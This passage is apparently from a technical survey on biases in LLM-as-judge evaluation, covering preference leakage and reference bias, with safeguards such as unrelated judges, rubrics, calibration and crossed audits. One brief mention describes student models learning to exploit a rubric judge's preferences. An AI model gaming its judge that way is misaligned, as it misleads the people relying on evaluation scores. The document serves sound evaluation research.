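On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini's best student scored nearly 29 points below DeepSeek's. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o was the judge, the two scored almost the same. Adding the reference to the second stage raised the score by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues take the improvement on both benchmarks as a sign that the method works even with a weaker teacher.

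Preference leakage could also produce this pattern, because GPT-4o is more closely related to GPT-4o mini than the older GPT-4 that judged AlpacaEval is. But if GPT-4o strongly favours students of GPT-4o mini, the student in the middle row, which trained without a reference in the second stage, should have benefited too, and it scored 12 points below its DeepSeek counterpart on Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks also differ in content, with more coding and mathematics in Arena-Hard. Rescoring the same Arena-Hard answers with a judge from another family would show how much of the 16.6 points remains.

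### A test that found no leakage

In their dental study, DeShong and colleagues looked for the same kind of bias with much newer judges. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching scenarios, each with a student's message and the feedback a good coach would give. The researchers set aside 200 for testing and used the rest to train two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 scenarios.

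Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the models' feedback on seven measures. They saw Claude's original feedback as a reference when scoring correctness and completeness, and had no reference for the other five measures. So for correctness and completeness, the training data, the references and one of the judges all came from the Claude family.

DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if Claude favours models trained on its text, the favouritism should grow with the amount of that text. They subtracted GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from Claude's and checked whether the difference increased between the smallest and largest training sets. They counted an increase as bias only if it was significant in both models. The table gives the differences for the two measures with references, on a scale from 0 to 1.

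| Measure | Model | 1,000 scenarios | 3,800 scenarios | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.168 | +0.109 |
| Correctness | Granite 4.1 8B | 0.200 | 0.148 | −0.053 |
| Completeness | Qwen3 8B | 0.002 | 0.074 | +0.071 |
| Completeness | Granite 4.1 8B | 0.112 | 0.076 | −0.036 |

All four changes are statistically significant, but the two models moved in opposite directions. None of the seven measures met the condition, and DeShong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a bias towards students of Claude. A separate check found no sign that the Qwen and Granite judges favoured the small model from their own family.

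The opposite movements count against a simple explanation in which more of Claude's text always brings a larger bonus. But the test would miss a bonus that had reached its full size after 1,000 scenarios, which the models went through three times in training. Claude gave higher scores for correctness than GPT-6.1 Sol did at every training size. That could be favouritism or ordinary leniency, and the test treats any constant difference as leniency. GPT-6.1 Sol is also a poor comparison, since it was the strictest of the five judges on correctness, completeness and safety.

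The study is even less informative about reference bias. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude judged the answers against the same references, which Claude wrote, so any bonus that both judges gave for resembling those references would cancel when one judge's score is subtracted from the other's. No dental expert rated the answers, and DeShong and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

Li and colleagues detected leakage by comparing students of several teachers and finding that each judge favoured its own students. Both dental models learned from Claude. Training another pair on GPT-6.1 Sol's feedback for the same scenarios would allow a similar comparison, and showing the judges each family's references in turn would also test for reference bias.

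## Safeguards and what each one removes

A developer can remove the circularity from an evaluation by giving one of the overlapping roles to a different model or a person. The training data are usually the hardest to change because they are part of what the developer wants to test, so most safeguards change the reference or the judge. Others edit the answers, correct the scores, or check the result against a measure that uses neither a reference nor a model judge.

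### References from other authors

The simplest rule is to leave out a model's own references when scoring that model, as Loem and colleagues do on the main Khmer leaderboard. This takes almost no extra work, but it is too narrow, because models in their benchmark also gained from references written by other models in the same family, and a student could gain from its teacher's. A safer rule excludes all references written by the student's teacher or the teacher's family. But two students with different teachers would then be scored against different references, and one set might be easier to match. Using a single set from an author unrelated to either teacher avoids that problem.

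Developers can also add more versions of each reference. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure or using more formal language. Each metric scored an answer against the original and all ten rewrites, and the highest score counted. On translations from the 2022 WMT competition, BLEU put pairs of systems in the same order as human experts 77.7% of the time, up from 71.5% with one reference. Across six metrics the average gain was 3.0 percentage points, although two trained metrics gained less, with COMET up 1.1 points and BLEURT unchanged.

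Ten rewrites of one reference all keep the original's choice of facts and any mistakes, so they are not equivalent to ten references by different authors. GPT-3.5 may also add its own patterns to the rewrites. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the rewrites favoured systems related to GPT-3.5.

When the references come from different authors, a student's advantage from resembling its teacher depends on how the metric combines the scores. Suppose a student's answers score 0.8 for resemblance to its teacher's reference and 0.5 for resemblance to an unrelated author's, while a rival's answers score 0.5 on both. If the metric takes the highest score, the student keeps its full advantage of 0.3. Averaging gives the student 0.65, which halves its advantage to 0.15.

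In Tang and colleagues' tests, averaging raised agreement on the order of systems by 2.2 points instead of 3.0, and for individual Chinese-to-English sentences, agreement was lower than with a single reference. Someone comparing two training methods needs only the order of systems, so losing 0.8 points seems acceptable to reduce the teacher's bonus.

Having experts write the references removes the teacher from that role, provided the experts don't start from a model's draft. Their time is expensive, and at the hour per question that Krumdick and colleagues' finance professionals needed, 500 questions would take 500 hours. Having experts edit drafts from an unrelated model is cheaper, but the references keep much of that model's style. Even fully human references don't remove a judge's preference for its own kind of answer. Koyama and colleagues still found that preference when their judges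 had human captions to compare with.

### Checklists in place of reference answers

A checklist of required points, often called a rubric, gives the judge no full answer to imitate. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, describe the usual form. Each criterion has a weight, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, and the score is

s = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reference's phrasing, order and tone drop out of the comparison.

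A checklist made from a reference answer may still carry over the reference's choice of content. If a developer turned the earlier reference about stale bread into a checklist, "recommends freezing bread" could become a criterion, and an answer that explained staling perfectly would lose marks for leaving it out. Direct tests of whether checklists inherit this bias seem to be lacking, but Rezaei and colleagues' results show that a score can depend heavily on knowing which points count. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 33% on a set of medical rubrics, and 78% when the researchers put each question's rubric in the prompt.

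That gain came without any new training in medicine. A student could gain a smaller advantage in the same way if the teacher wrote the rubrics and the student had learned which points that teacher usually includes. To limit this, a developer can ask an unrelated author to write the criteria from the question alone, then have an expert delete any that a good answer need not meet. The main drawback is the expert time this requires.

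A rubric still needs a judge. Rezaei and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which models trained against one rubric judge learned to exploit its preferences. The models' answers scored high with that judge, but a panel of judges from other model families did not prefer them.

### A judge unrelated to the teacher

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) introduces a system for ranking models on a custom task without human labels. A model writes the questions, references and rubric. The candidate models then answer the questions, and judges from several developers score the answers. Judges may not score models from their own developer.

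In some of the experiments an OpenAI model had judged OpenAI candidates, so Apartsin and Aperstein could test the rule's effect by dropping those judges. Every ranking stayed the same, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. All three judges had agreed about every answer to the factual questions, so dropping one could not have changed anything there. The candidates also ranged from GPT-4o mini to a Llama model with three billion parameters, which made the ranking hard to change.

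The rule also allows two of the overlaps that matter here. The judge can be related to the model that wrote the references. It can also be related to the model that supplied the student's training data, because the rule goes by developer. A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers counts as Meta's, so GPT-4o may judge it. Preference leakage works through this second overlap. To prevent it, a developer has to choose the judge based on which model supplied the training data. Developers can do this for students they trained, but often not for released models, whose makers seldom publish their data sources.

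Mixed panels reduce the influence of any one judge, but their make-up can still change the result. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced panel of four judges, one from each model family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed the outcome in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons, and using only Gemma changed it in 58.3%.

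These changes are not all errors. On comparisons where two human raters agreed, the balanced panel matched their verdict only 57.1% of the time, so departing from it will sometimes be an improvement. Family preference doesn't explain all of the changes either. Gemma named a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. If a judge had a real preference and expressed it with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts would conflict with probability

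2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that the order of the answers is influencing the verdict. Developers can run this check without any human labels, at the cost of judging every pair twice.

Evaluators should also record which judge gave each score. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to measure flattery and false agreement in eight Gemini models. The code could switch to a different Gemini judge, for example when the usage quota ran out, but it did not record which judge scored each response. Keough found no sign of a switch but could not rule one out. An outside judge, DeepSeek-V3, was more lenient than Gemini by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, which counts against simple favouritism. But the study tested only Gemini models, so it can't show whether the Gemini judge would have favoured them over a rival's.

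Some overlaps between the training judge and the final grader do little harm because any bias would favour the method that didn't win. Rezaei and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen models on rubrics. One rewarded answers that GPT-4o mini judged to meet the criteria, and the other used no judge. GPT-5.4, from the same developer as GPT-4o mini, then graded both. The method without a judge did about as well, gaining 6.1 points on medical questions against 5.9. Any bias from the shared developer would probably have helped the method that used GPT-4o mini, so it is unlikely to explain why the method without a judge did as well.

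### Why consensus keeps a shared bias

Adding judges helps only with errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose judge k gives answer i the score

sᵢₖ = qᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢₖ

where qᵢ is the answer's quality, cᵢ is a bias that every judge shares, and eᵢₖ is the judge's own error. Averaging many judges shrinks the eᵢₖ terms if they are independent, but leaves cᵢ as it was. Nor can disagreement reveal cᵢ, because it cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from another's. If every judge sees the same reference and rewards resemblance to it, the common part of that bonus belongs to cᵢ. A larger panel will then give a more consistent score with the same reference bias in it.

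*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, has this limit. It had ten models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, as in chess, where a win earns points and a win over a stronger opponent earns more. A small neural network adjusted how much each verdict counted, based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The network was trained to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

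On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human labels rose from 0.651 to 0.812, and the spread between judges fell by 63%. But averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so someone who has already paid for ten judges would apparently do better to average them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that agreement among judges can be misleading. When they removed the inputs that compared answers with the judge's own, the judges' ratings moved slightly closer together, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, well below where it had started. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method may reinforce it.

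*CoEval* includes a different kind of consensus, which gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest. This works well against isolated failures. Adding three deliberately broken judges cut the plain average's correlation with benchmark scores from 0.238 to 0.126, while the weighted version's stayed at 0.228. But when five judges shared one systematic error and four were sound, the five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed.

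Judges from different developers share more errors than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they had access to the correct labels.

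The exact figure may not apply to a shared taste for one teacher's style, because it comes from classification mistakes. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the same panel chose the better of two chatbot answers. Three or four judges from different families probably provide most of the benefit of a panel, and the money for the rest would be better spent on a second set of references or on human ratings.

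### Rewriting the answers and correcting the scores

Removing the teacher's style from answers, to keep the judge from rewarding it, has had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment, it roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. When they tested paraphrasing as a remedy on a different set of answers, it made the bias slightly worse.

The remedy test used chatbot answers that people had already compared in pairs. Li and colleagues chose pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them. They measured an error bias:

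E = (share of the student's true losses that the judge calls wins) − (share of its true wins that the judge calls losses)

If GPT-4 declares the student the winner in 30% of the comparisons it should lose, and fails to do so in 12% of those it should win, E is 18 points. E is zero when the two error rates are equal.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changing the judge's prompt | 18.3 |
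| Asking the judge to reason first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration, with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things and used different answers, students and judges. The leakage score falls whenever the two judges' verdicts move closer together, which can happen without either judge becoming more accurate if rewriting makes all the answers more alike. The error bias compares one judge with human verdicts, so it falls only if that judge's mistakes become more evenly balanced. A lower leakage score after rewriting therefore doesn't by itself show that the ranking has become more accurate.

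Rewriting can also make a clear explanation less clear or introduce errors.

Contextual calibration worked best because it used a separate set of examples to estimate the judge's bias and adjusted the scores accordingly. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. A low error bias doesn't mean a judge is accurate, since a judge that got 40% of the wins and 40% of the losses wrong would have an error bias of zero. An adjustment based on Vicuna's answers may also not suit a newer student model.

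Any such correction has to be estimated separately for each training method. *CoEval* has no counterpart to this step, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score, and its method can allow for a judge that performs better on some answers than others. The basic arithmetic shows why this matters. If a judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and passes a share s of a student's answers overall, the student's true success rate is

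b = (s − f) / (t − f)

In this invented case, two students are equally good, but the judge is more easily fooled by the one that writes like its teacher.

| | Imitating student | Other student |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers that the judge passes (t) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes (f) | 30% | 10% |
| Judge's pass rate (s) | 66% | 58% |
| Corrected with the average f of 20% | 65.7% | 54.3% |
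| Corrected with each student's own f | 60% | 60% |

Using one average error rate for both students widens the false gap from 8 points to more than 11. Using each student's own rate removes it, but estimating those rates requires trustworthy labels for a sample of each student's answers.

### Measures from outside the loop

Tests with checkable outcomes supply such labels with little effort. A program can run code or compare a number with a proven solution, and neither the teacher's style nor the judge's preferences affect the result. But these tests are least available where they would help most. When Li and colleagues sorted their questions by type, mathematics showed the least preference leakage, while writing and programming showed more. A student can also improve at mathematics while getting worse at giving advice, so these tests can confirm only part of a ranking.

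For the rest, developers need human raters who don't know which student wrote which answer. The raters should not see the teacher's reference either, or they may reward resemblance to it. They need enough expertise and time to check facts, since fluent imitation impressed the raters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, points out that adding a new model later could mean repeating the whole study, because the original experts may no longer be available and a new group would give somewhat different ratings.

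Combining a few human labels with many model judgments is an obvious way to save money. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much it can save. The method they study, prediction-powered inference, estimates a model's true score as

(average judge score on many questions) + (average of human score minus judge score on a few)

The second part measures the judge's bias on questions that people have also scored, then removes it. If those questions are a random sample, the result is correct on average, however biased the judge is.

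The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge scores for the model under test. At best, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that for pass-or-fail scores, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model succeeds at the task. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels. In their experiments the saving was usually smaller, and with pass-or-fail scores it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

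If two students each succeed about 60% of the time and their errors are independent, 400 human-labelled answers per student give a standard error of about 3.5 points on the difference between their success rates. A judge that doubled the effective number of labels would reduce this to about 2.4 points. That is a useful gain, but a two-point gap between the training methods would still be too small to establish.

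A judge that agrees closely with people is still subject to the limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with the true scores 85% of the time and still be biased by up to 15 points in either direction, and by different amounts for different models. In the worst case, its ranking is reliable only when two models differ by more than 30 points. Real judges will usually do better, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to establish that a given judge does.

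The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering. A sound expert reference can make judging easier, which is a good reason to keep references in an evaluation. If a reference makes the judge more accurate than the students, it could also reduce the number of human labels needed, and evaluators could still use those labels to detect any bonus for resemblance.

### A crossed audit

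Before paying for many human labels, a developer can test whether the choice of reference author affects the scores. The developer keeps the answers and the judge fixed and scores every answer twice, once with each of two authors' references.

In the earlier example, with a weight of 3 on resemblance, student A (quality 6.0, resemblance 0.8) beat student B (quality 6.6, resemblance 0.5) by 8.4 to 8.1. Now suppose an unrelated author writes a second set of references, and both students have a resemblance of 0.5 to it. A then scores 6.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 and loses to B, which scores 6.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 8.1.

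| Author of the reference | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's teacher | 8.4 | 8.1 | +0.3 |
| Unrelated author | 7.5 | 8.1 | −0.6 |

A's lead changes by 0.9. The students' quality cancels out of this change, and so does any general leniency of the judge, which leaves only the effect of resemblance:

3 × [(0.8 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.5)] = 0.9

If the change is larger than the judge's ordinary variation between runs, the reversal proves that the ranking depends on who wrote the reference, but not that B is the better student. Suppose instead that A's quality is 6.9 and its resemblance to its teacher's references is only 0.5. The second author happens to write unlike A, so A's resemblance to the second set is 0.2. B is the same as before. A now scores 6.9 + 1.5 = 8.4 with the first set and 6.9 + 0.6 = 7.5 with the second. All four scores match the table, but A is better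 and the teacher's references give the right order.

Measuring resemblance directly would help tell these cases apart, since A's resemblance would be 0.8 and 0.5 in one and 0.5 and 0.2 in the other. But a similarity measure may miss features the judge rewards. One author's references may also be more accurate than the other's, which would change the scores for a legitimate reason. Experts should therefore check samples of both sets, and blind human ratings should decide which ranking to believe.

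A stable ranking doesn't prove fairness either, because the two reference authors may share habits. Adding a judge from a second model family makes the audit more informative. With 500 questions, two students, two reference authors and two judges, the audit takes 4,000 ratings and no extra human labels. A fuller version also trains each method a second time, on the second author's answers. If a student's advantage comes from imitation, it should then appear with references from whichever author taught that student. This requires two more training runs, but it lets the developer score every student against references from the author that did not teach it.

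### Comparing two training methods

Someone choosing between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, for example, could proceed in this order:

1. List who supplied the training answers, the preference labels, the references and the judge. Include the teacher's own sources if they are known.
2. Choose a main judge from a family unrelated to any teacher or labeller. Run pairwise comparisons in both orders, and replace the judge if more than half of its verdicts reverse.
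3. Get references or checklists from an author unrelated to the teachers, and have experts check a sample. Keep the teacher's references for the audit.
4. Run tests with checkable outcomes on the abilities that matter for the intended use.
5. Score the same answers with both sets of references and at least two judges. Record the judge, the reference and the prompt for every score.
6. Have qualified people compare a random sample of the answers without seeing the references or knowing which method produced which answer. Use their ratings to correct the judge separately for each method.
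7. Name a winner only if the corrected difference is larger than its margin of error. If the ranking changes with the reference author and the human ratings can't separate the methods, report that the comparison is undecided.
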